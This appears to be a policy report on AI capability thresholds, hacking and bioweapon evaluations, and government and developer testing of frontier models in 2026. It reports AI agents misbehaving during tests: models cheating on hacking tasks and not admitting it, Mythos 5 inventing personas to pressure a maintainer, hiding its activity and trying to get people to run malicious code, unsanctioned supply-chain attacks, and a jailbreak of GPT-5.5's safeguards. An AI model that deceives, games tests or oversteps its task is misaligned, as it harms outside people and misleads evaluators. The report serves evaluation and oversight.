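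None of the three companies specifies numerically how much help counts as "meaningful" or "significant". For their trial, Amazon's researchers required an improvement of at least 10% of the scoring scale. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but setting one in advance would prevent a company from deciding what "meaningful" means after seeing the results.

OpenAI's hacking thresholds describe what a model can do, without specifying who is using it. This suits tests in which agents work alone, but evaluators still have to decide how many systems are "many" and which targets count as well defended. Under Anthropic's July policy, Mythos 5.1 had no danger level for hacking, whereas OpenAI put Astra at its highest level.

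### What happens when a model crosses one

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capabilities as ones that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capabilities as ones that could open unprecedented routes. A model with High capabilities needs strong safeguards before release. One with Critical capabilities also needs them during development, because someone could steal it or it could cause harm inside the company before release. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

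According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally made a similar promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

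For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect model weights at roughly level 4 of RAND's five-level security scale. Anthropic itself promises safeguards at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more uses. It still commits to delaying its most advanced models if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. These commitments to delay apply when a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research, so crossing only a weapons threshold does not trigger them.

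Company leaders make the final decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the leadership can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy approve the risk assessment. The board and a separate trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Google DeepMind's framework refers only to "the appropriate governance function".

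### When a company can't rule out a danger

These are some of the developers' recent classifications:

| Model | Danger | Developer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hacking | High |
| Astra | Hacking | Possibly Critical in early August 2026, later judged Critical |
| Mythos 5 | Known chemical and biological weapons | Treated as having reached the threshold |
| Mythos 5 | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Below the threshold, but much less clearly than earlier models |
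| Fable 5.1 | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Below the threshold, with "some uncertainty" |

The evidence often doesn't settle whether a model is dangerous, so a company has to decide how to treat the model in the meantime. Under a precautionary classification, the company treats it as dangerous until the company can show otherwise.

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons, although it had not established that the model had done so.

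OpenAI took a similar approach to biology. In June 2025, as its models neared the High threshold, it announced stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security controls. The following month it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer, as High, although it had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

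Precaution makes sense when a missed danger would cost far more than a false alarm. Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost $20 million in lost sales and wasted work, while releasing a dangerous model without them would cause $2 billion of damage. If the safeguards would prevent all of that damage, they are worth having when there is more than a 1% chance that the model is dangerous. If they would prevent only half of it, the threshold rises to 2%.

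A company may make this calculation differently from the public, since it loses the $20 million itself while other people suffer most of the $2 billion. Precaution also makes the classification system less useful. If a company places every new model above the threshold because it can't prove otherwise, people can no longer use the label to identify the most dangerous models.

The clearest recent example of precaution is OpenAI's handling of its model Astra. The company concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring Astra's written reasoning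 whenever the model worked as an agent, including during training, so that its security team could interrupt dangerous activity.

OpenAI did not announce a complete halt to development, but it had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical. The announcement was useful to outsiders because it came before release, while the evidence was still uncertain.

Anthropic has become less precautionary in classifying models, though not necessarily in restricting them. It judged Mythos 5 to be below the novel-weapons threshold, while acknowledging that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the 2025 rule, Anthropic would have struggled to describe such a model as far from a novel-weapons threshold.

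Anthropic had revised that threshold in late May 2026, shortly before releasing Mythos 5, saying that the new wording tracked the threat better. Mowshowitz criticises the revision for counting only models that can substitute for scarce human expertise and ignoring other ways a model might help. His objection is strong, because a model could still make a team that already has that expertise much faster or more likely to succeed.

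Yet the public could not use all of these abilities. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it is hard to distinguish legitimate research from weapons work, and later released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards. Users faced these limits even though the company had not placed the model above its highest weapons threshold. The formal classification still matters because a company can relax a product's filters later, and outsiders need to know what the unfiltered model can do.

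A company that is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold can also do the extra analysis that crossing it would require. When Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automated research, it committed to publishing a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

Google DeepMind's tracked level for stealth and situational awareness is precautionary. A model reaches it if the company can't rule out that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. The company then assesses the risk periodically, including the risk from internal use. The GovAI commentary calls the definition vague and says it's unclear which tests would show that a model had reached this level.

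### The NSA's secret threshold

Section 3 of the White House order of June 2026 gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing and scoring models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency. Agencies can share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".

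The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no minimum period and does not require stronger safeguards for covered models. It states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Crossing the NSA's threshold therefore has far fewer consequences than crossing a company's. The threshold identifies models the government would like to examine early, but it doesn't determine whether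 they are safe to release.

The Congressional Research Service warned that the arrangement could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. It also noted that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems would make those systems an attractive target for attackers.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that the government had finished the framework by its deadline, according to a White House official, and that talks on the next steps were under way. The administration did not publish the framework, and The Information reported that it was still refusing to release information about it in early November.

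By then it was unclear how voluntary the system was. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the government was already controlling releases. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

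The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes the administration, accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model. It wants Congress to set the rules, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Its concern about secrecy is reasonable whichever party is in power, because without public criteria an administration could give its political allies early access and deny it to their opponents.

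There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Realistic hacking tests may involve flaws that nobody has fixed or techniques that American intelligence agencies use. Developers could train their models on published tasks, making the scores meaningless. Publishing the exact threshold might also show foreign governments which attacks American networks can't withstand.

But secrecy makes the threshold harder to use and correct. The law firm Ropes & Gray says that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that the public can't comment on the criteria as it usually can on federal standards. Foreign companies may also be reluctant to give their models to an American spy agency.

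In an October paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu objects to letting the NSA's director both set and apply the standard. To avoid this, Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money because their contracts restrict outside work. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

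Liu's proposal would catch some technical errors without revealing the tests. It would provide less independence from the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already has contracts with them. A better arrangement would also include assessors who report to Congress. The government could publish a plain description of the threshold and what happens when a model crosses it, while keeping the test questions and exact scores classified.

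### Thresholds based on harm

Lawmakers can instead start from the amount of harm they want to prevent. California's 2025 law, for example, treats a risk as catastrophic if it could involve 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. It requires large developers to explain how they assess whether their models could pose such a risk, but lets them choose the capability thresholds.

OpenAI's threshold for economic damage is more than 100 times as high as California's. A cyberattack that did $10 billion of damage would exceed California's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's. A company could therefore correctly report that a model poses no severe risk under its own policy, even if the model could cause a catastrophe as California law defines it.

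Figures for deaths and damage are easier for the public to understand than "meaningful" help, and lawmakers can use them to compare an AI disaster with other disasters. But they can't replace capability thresholds, because evaluators have to judge a model before it causes harm. They must estimate which abilities would make the harm likely, so two companies could apply the same legal definition to the same model and reach different conclusions.

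*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal from November, would have the government make that judgement for every developer. NIST would work with the Energy Department's laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to create a common hazard scale. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would have its own required safeguards. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Independent examiners inside the companies would then check the safeguards.

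This scale is based on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds and what would happen if that material escaped. Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4, with stricter protection for laboratories that handle more dangerous microbes. Similarly, the government could rate an AI model by what it can do without safeguards, then decide which safeguards it needs.

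AI models are harder to rate than plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, because a model's abilities depend on its tools, its budget and its users' skill. No model could break into the test network Zero Energy a few months before Astra did, so most new models may soon reach a level that seems extreme when officials define it. The agencies would have to retest models after major changes and revise the scale regularly. A common scale would still be a large improvement, because a hacking model's danger level would no longer depend on which company built it.

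## How far can the test results be trusted?

If a model breaks into a test network, it clearly can do so, but if it fails, it may only have had too little time or poor tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a demonstrated ability a lower bound on what the model can do. A developer that wants to place a model below a danger threshold needs evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability, which is harder to get.

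A successful test result may also be misleading if the model cheated. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating in its hacking tests tried to cheat by taking actions outside the scope of the task. None had been prompted to do so. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs for each model.

Suppose a model appears to solve 60% of its tasks and cheats in 13% of its runs. If every cheating run counts as a success and would otherwise have failed, the real success rate is 47%. Asking the models whether they had cheated did not reliably reveal it, so evaluators have to check what each model did.

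### How effort changes a score

Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. They can give the model better tools, more attempts or a larger budget of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how much the budget matters:

| Test | Smaller budget | Larger budget | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's narrow hacking tasks, best models | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million | Length of task solved 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14 |
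| Software engineering | 1 million | 10 million | Performance rose by about 25% |
| Mathematics and academic questions | 1 million | 5 million | Performance rose by about 22% |
| The Last Ones, a simulated company network | Under 30 million | 30 million or more | Models completed the whole attack for the first time |

The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because the longest task in the hacking suite that AISI described in May would take a person 12 hours. But two hours and 14 hours can both describe the same model, and the difference is big enough to change a decision. In the previous section's example, a company set its alert at 16.5-hour tasks. If abilities double every 4.7 months, a model that manages two-hour tasks is about 14 months from the alert, while one that manages 14-hour tasks is about a month away.

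A small token budget also makes progress look slower, because newer models make better use of extra tokens and a cap therefore limits them more than older ones. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with the larger budget. At that rate, the 4.7-month doubling time would shrink to roughly three months.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes earlier work with Irregular, shows that a tool can also affect test results. AISI gave the models software that condensed what they had already done, so that they could keep track of a long task. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. AISI could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the software rather than the models.

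These larger tests were still cheap for an attacker, at about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. They are more expensive for evaluators, who need many tasks and several runs of each to get a reliable average. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds five points, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens adds about 22 points and costs 20 times as much.

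Irregular suggests judging a budget by its cost per success, the cost of all the attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a tiny budget, this figure is very high because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra money goes mostly to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. The lowest cost per success is a reasonable estimate of what an attacker would pay.

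Extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. Biological work often lacks such quick feedback, so a larger budget may reveal less there than in hacking.

Unequal effort can also distort comparisons between models. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, but this is more likely to be too long than too short, because AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models. To check one possible source of error, it repeated the narrow-task tests with 50 million tokens and more tasks, and each open model still matched the same closed one.

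### Tests that models outgrow

A test is saturated when the best models all score near its maximum, so it can't rank them. For example, in Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored almost the same on simulated network attacks, but Astra solved more than twice as many challenges in the much harder FrontierCyber suite. On individual tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, Astra scored 100% and Sol 85%, but a score of 100% doesn't show how far above the test's level a model is.

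OpenAI had the same problem with ExploitBench, the browser-exploit test, on which Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. On ExploitGym, a harder test, OpenAI reports 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for Sol, which leaves room to measure improvement. There may be less room than it appears, because the version OpenAI was running in July included some impossible tasks.

Biology question sets become less useful even before models reach the maximum score. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. If a later model outperformed 99%, both would count as better than an expert, and the comparison with people would no longer help an official decide which model needs stronger safeguards.

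Evaluators can write harder tests, but they can't compare the new results with old ones. AISI has 96 narrow hacking tasks and uses 70 of them for comparisons over time. A new test can also go from too hard to too easy in a single model generation, as AISI's Zero Energy network did between Sol and Astra. The results show that Astra is better, but not by how much. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI is developing new methods and warns against treating any one benchmark as a precise measure.

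### Test networks and real ones

The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it probably overstates what a model could do in a well-defended network. Suppose a model could finish all 32 steps every time if no one intervened. If a security team had a 5% chance at each step of noticing the intruder and shutting it out, the model would finish only 19% of the time. With a 1% chance at each step, it would finish 72% of the time. The success rate depends heavily on the chance of discovery, which the range doesn't measure.

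Zero Energy is more realistic, but it also had no human or AI team responding to incidents. Zorz notes that, unlike at a typical company, nobody was using the network and it had none of the old, half-forgotten systems that real networks accumulate. Ordinary users and old systems often give attackers a way in, so their absence may have made the test harder. The network's security patches dated from before September 2026, so a real company in the same state would have been about three months behind on patches when AISI published the results in December.

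Tests can also understate the danger when models are tested without human help. AISI found that on The Last Ones, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 on average, then stalled. A skilled attacker might have helped it continue.

Trying the models in real organisations is one way to find out more. The British government department DSIT and the national cyber agency, NCSC, say in *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real performance. Their joint centre is exploring how the government can use frontier models safely in its own cyber defence. That work can show how models perform on real systems, although finding weaknesses for a cooperative owner is easier than attacking one who fights back.

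Models can also recognise tests and behave differently in them. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent had identified the institute by name when asked to investigate its surroundings. This was only one agent, and it had been prompted to look for clues, so the result doesn't show how often models recognise ordinary tests.

### When agents under test attacked real people

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its testing systems through an anonymity network. Staff found that an AI agent in a routine hacking test had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, and stopped the tests within an hour. AISI had given the agents internet access, as was normal in its hacking tests, so they had not escaped. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

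AISI compared two cyber ranges using seven models in 122 runs. It found 19 actions outside the scope of the test across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept its code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

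By these numbers, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 35 for Sol and none of 44 for the other five models. But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. A single agent's behaviour may therefore account for much of the total.

According to AISI, the agents were trying to complete their task, much like those that broke into Hugging Face the same month. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task, but agents also did so when the instructions were correct. AISI had assumed that models with alignment training would not need to be told to stay off other people's systems, so nobody had told them. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they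 were dealing with real people, or how likely such behaviour is outside tests.

AISI disclosed the incident in August and paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. With support from the NCSC, it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered the design of the tests and their environments. The August plan had also included checking that each task can be solved by the intended route.

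These precautions are still necessary with newer models. In late September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks reach victims through software they trust.

Making tests safer can make them less realistic. A human attacker can look things up and download tools. A model tested without internet access can't, so it may fail for reasons that have little to do with its ability. Evaluators can copy useful tools and documents into a closed network, but they have to guess in advance what a model will need. Monitoring can also lead evaluators to underestimate a model if it stops an unusual approach that was within the rules and would have worked.

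Fixing weak tests can increase the risk that an agent goes out of bounds. Larger budgets give it more time to do so, and harder tasks, which evaluators need once models saturate the old ones, may encourage it to. AISI thinks there is good reason to believe that nearly impossible tasks push models towards methods that break the rules.

Evaluators should accept some loss of realism, because they can account for a known restriction when they interpret a low score and repeat the test later with better tools, but they can't undo an attack on someone who never agreed to take part. Scores from before and after the October changes may not be directly comparable, so it would help if AISI ran a few older models under the new rules.

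### Asking forecasters instead

Officials can't test by experiment whether AI makes a pandemic more likely, but they can ask experts and people with a good record of prediction to estimate the chance of a precisely defined event. In a structured forecast, participants give their estimates as numbers, which the organisers can combine and later compare with what happened.

The 2025 laboratory trial with novices is a rare check on such forecasts of misuse risk. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with AI models to complete the core tasks.

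The forecasters gave each of the 76 members of the internet group a 12% chance of finishing, and five finished. If 12% were right, five or fewer would finish about 9% of the time, so that forecast was not clearly wrong. The forecast for the group with models was badly wrong, because a 27% chance would mean about 21 successes and there were four. The forecasters were therefore much worse at judging how far the models would help than at judging how hard the work was.

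Projecting a trend can instead understate a capability. AISI revised its November 2025 estimate of the growth in hacking ability sharply upwards within three months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The error in biology overstated the help models gave, so no simple correction would fix both errors.

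Estimates of the final harm are even harder to check. For example, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. If the annual risk rose from 0.5% to 1%, the chance of ten years without an outbreak would fall only from about 95% to 90%, so a decade without one would be little evidence of whether the forecast was right.

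Forecasters can build a record much faster by predicting the results of trials and hacking tests before evaluators run them. When officials ask forecasters about an outbreak, they could then give more weight to those whose predictions were right.

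## How do government evaluators and developers judge differently?

Government evaluators and developers can get similar results from the same model and still judge it differently, because they have different decisions to make. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and OpenAI both tested how well GPT-5.5 could hack, with mostly consistent results. AISI used its findings to describe which networks the model might be able to attack, while OpenAI had to decide whether to sell the model.

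### Two judgements of GPT-5.5

OpenAI gave AISI a near-final version of GPT-5.5 and another version that refused fewer requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, a safety report published on 23 April 2026, describes AISI's results alongside the company's own.

| | AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow hacking tasks | The model solved 66.7% of expert tasks on a single attempt and 90.5% within five, plus all the easier tasks | The model did so well on professional-level puzzles that the test could no longer measure improvement |
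| Attacks on simulated networks | One success in ten attempts on a 32-step company network, and none on an industrial control system | At least one success in 16 attempts on 14 of 15 scenarios |
| Real software | No results reported | Searches lasting several days found promising flaws in well-defended software, but produced no complete exploit |
| Budget | Up to 50 million tokens for a narrow task and 100 million for a network, with results still improving at the limit | "High" computing budgets for the searches in real software, with no figure given |
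| Safeguards | Experts built a jailbreak in six hours that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied | The final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks confirmed in other outside tests |
| Conclusion | The model may be able to attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it has access | High hacking ability but not Critical, and safe enough to release with stronger safeguards |

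Much of the gap between AISI's 10% and OpenAI's 93% on the network tests could come from the scoring. OpenAI records a pass if any of 16 attempts succeeds, so a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would pass about 81% of the time. AISI's network was probably harder too. The previous model, GPT-5.4, passed 11 of OpenAI's 15 scenarios but never completed AISI's attack.

The two therefore agree about what the model did but disagree about which abilities matter most. AISI built its networks around common weaknesses such as unpatched software, badly chosen settings and reused passwords. OpenAI's Critical level concerns unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, so a model that could break into any poorly secured company could still fall below it. AISI's finding is more useful to a small hospital with old servers.

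AISI's tests also can't show whether OpenAI was right to rule out Critical. The evidence for ruling it out comes from OpenAI's own searches, in which GPT-5.5 was good at finding leads but poor at choosing which to pursue and at turning them into working exploits.

According to The Decoder, AISI also compared GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and concluded that hacking ability was growing as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A government needs to know about this broader trend to plan its defences, but the trend has little bearing on whether a company should release a particular product.

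The published figures differ slightly. Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on expert tasks in AISI's own evaluation instead of 66.7%, which put it ahead of Mythos Preview rather than behind. The percentages are consistent with a set of 21 tasks, in which case they differ by one task. The margin of error is about 16 points, so neither ranking is reliable.

The two sides come closest to real disagreement when judging safeguards. After AISI reported its jailbreak, OpenAI changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem in the version it supplied prevented AISI from checking the final set-up. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that the safeguards reduced the risk enough, and the company released the model. Both sides could agree on these facts and still draw different conclusions, since OpenAI relied on its other tests, while a British official could say only that AISI had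 defeated an earlier version and hadn't been able to test the changes.

### The American view of the same model

CAISI, the US testing centre, also examined GPT-5.5 before its release. Working with other government bodies, it tested whether the model could help biology experts in imagined scenarios relevant to national security. It found no broad increase in these abilities over a version of GPT-5 that rarely refused requests.

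OpenAI nonetheless classified GPT-5.5 as High for biological and chemical weapons. The two judgements are compatible because they use different baselines and concern different users. CAISI asked whether the model gave experts more help than GPT-5 did. OpenAI's High level concerns help for novices, and the company has had safeguards for that level since GPT-5, so GPT-5.5 could be rated High without being more dangerous than GPT-5.

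In OpenAI's own biology results, GPT-5.5 beat the median expert's score of 22.1% on virology troubleshooting questions but did worse than experts at correcting mistakes in published laboratory protocols. It could barely tell which of five similar proteins would bind to a target.

The two governments' evaluators judged GPT-5.5's improvement at hacking differently. CAISI found that it did better than earlier GPT models on automated tests, but its experts saw only a "marginal" increase over GPT-5.3-Codex when they probed the model by hand. AISI saw GPT-5.5 complete a network attack that GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 had both failed. The findings may differ because hands-on probing and automated tests pick up different things, but readers can't tell because CAISI's published findings are only a few sentences in OpenAI's report, without scores.

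### Six points of difference

The table gives a documented example for each point.

| | Developers | Government evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | OpenAI asked whether GPT-5.5 was fit to release | CAISI asked whether it could help experts in scenarios relevant to national security |
| Access to the model | OpenAI could test any version for as long as it liked | AISI had two versions and could not check the final safeguards |
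| Secret threat information | OpenAI investigates accounts that show signs of dangerous hacking | US intelligence agencies can test a model on classified networks |
| Incentives | OpenAI earns money from GPT-5.5 | The NSA uses Anthropic's Mythos in its own work |
| What they publish | OpenAI published its results and its reasons | AISI published an evaluation of GPT-5.5, while CAISI's findings appeared in OpenAI's report |
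| Power to act | OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking help to vetted users | CAISI depends on voluntary cooperation, though other parts of the government can apply pressure |

Both sides have secret information about threats. An intelligence agency may know which techniques a foreign state uses and which American networks are weak. A developer sees what people ask its models to do, which is how Anthropic discovered the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025. Each would judge a model better with some of the other's information.

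Governments also have their own interests. In April, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the military was expanding its use of Anthropic's tools while the Pentagon argued in court that using them threatened national security. NIST says CAISI's mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. That gives CAISI a reason to judge American models more leniently than Chinese ones, though there is no evidence that this has changed a test result.

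Access can also depend on politics. AISI was among the foreign bodies that lost access to Mythos when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models in June, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

Government bodies that publish more about AI models tend to have less power over the developers. AISI publishes detailed findings about American models but has no authority over the companies that make them. The American government has much more power over those companies, though it publishes much less. When it asked for a limited first release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI complied and told officials which partners were taking part.

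### The agreements of May 2026

CAISI gets its access through agreements with individual companies. On 5 May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The other two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreements from August 2024, which CAISI had since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

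Under the agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release and do joint research. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. With GPT-5.5, CAISI's hacking experts used the launch version and switched to the less restricted one when the model refused. This method shows what a determined user might get from the model, but makes it harder to tell how much of the help came from the version the public can use.

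The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use scenarios based on secret intelligence without revealing them to the public. CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, so it needs other agencies for classified testing. They take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, whose members can join an evaluation and regularly give CAISI feedback. An agency that knows about nuclear weapons or foreign hackers can therefore contribute without negotiating separately with every developer.

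Companies take part voluntarily. The announcement refers to "driving voluntary product improvements" and mentions no penalty for withholding a model and no power to delay a release. A company may be more willing to hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards off if the evaluators can't punish it for the result. But it could also stop cooperating when it has the most to hide.

### Did Mythos break into classified systems?

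The most alarming result attributed to a government test is one of the hardest to check. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours instead of weeks. Warner said the information came from General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

A US official later gave the Associated Press a more limited account, published in KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official, who spoke anonymously, confirmed that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems. The official said the model had identified certain flaws within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and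 Anthropic declined to comment.

Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in The Economist, said it would be a mistake to take the remark literally. Straight Arrow reported that he thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and that he regretted not adding that caveat. The exercise tested the government's own defences, and no outsider had broken in, despite claims to the contrary on social media.

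Security specialists had further doubts. IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) linked the result to the difficulty of modernising old and custom-built systems. Finding flaws quickly would be less surprising if the networks were full of old software. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote in a letter that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They had a reason to play down the danger because they were asking the government to lift its restrictions on the models. Warner was arguing for compulsory testing, so he had a reason to stress the danger.

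The public evidence fits both Warner's account and the anonymous official's. Suppose the testers tried Mythos on ten networks, and within hours it found a flaw in nine of them. If it took control of all nine, Warner's account would be right. If it took control of only one, the official's account would be exactly right, though someone speaking loosely might still say that Mythos had broken into almost all of them.

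To settle the question, outsiders would need to know how many systems the testers tried, what access Mythos started with, how much people helped it, whether anyone was defending the networks, and how long a human team would have taken. The remark about weeks seems to imply that human testers could already get in but took longer, so Mythos may have added only speed, which is still serious.

The NSA has good reason not to say which systems were weak, but it could still publish the number of systems tested, the starting conditions and the share the model took over. The same information makes AISI's tests useful even when outsiders can't repeat them. Without it, the claim shows little about what Mythos could do alone, though it is good evidence that the model helped skilled testers find flaws in important systems.

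On 4 August, Warner and four other Democratic senators criticised the administration's standards for judging a model's risk to national security as opaque (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Wang reported the same day that the White House had not disclosed which measures its new testing framework would use or when companies would begin using it (*White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026).

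### What CAISI may publish

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the June executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see, and said the Journal had relied on unnamed sources.

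Both Republicans and Democrats objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He praised the NSA's expertise but argued that CAISI's public work helps American researchers and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

Since then, according to NIST, CAISI has published assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI, and advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, the centre asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on draft guidance about measuring uplift.

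NIST's list contains no assessment of an American model since June, and the joint report on Kimi K3 gave only average scores for the leading American models. Any pause was therefore either short or limited to American models. It may also have changed less than the news suggested, because the model assessments NIST lists from the previous year were also of Chinese models, from DeepSeek.

Even CAISI's reports on Chinese models have become narrower. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House's select committee on China, complained on 13 August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in its latest assessments. The administration's own AI plan had called for the centre to study both and publish the results "as appropriate". In Britain, by contrast, AISI published unflattering findings about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September and named the model.

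Americans therefore learn what their government thinks of an American model mainly from the company selling it. OpenAI may have summarised CAISI's work on GPT-5.5 fairly, but nobody outside the two organisations can compare the summary with the original.

### Who checks the checkers?

One objection to developers' judgments is that they assess their own models. OpenAI defined the Critical level, chose the tests, ran most of them and interpreted the results. In its report, OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model can do, yet uses them to rule out the Critical level, even though scores on AISI's tests were still rising when those tests reached their token limits.

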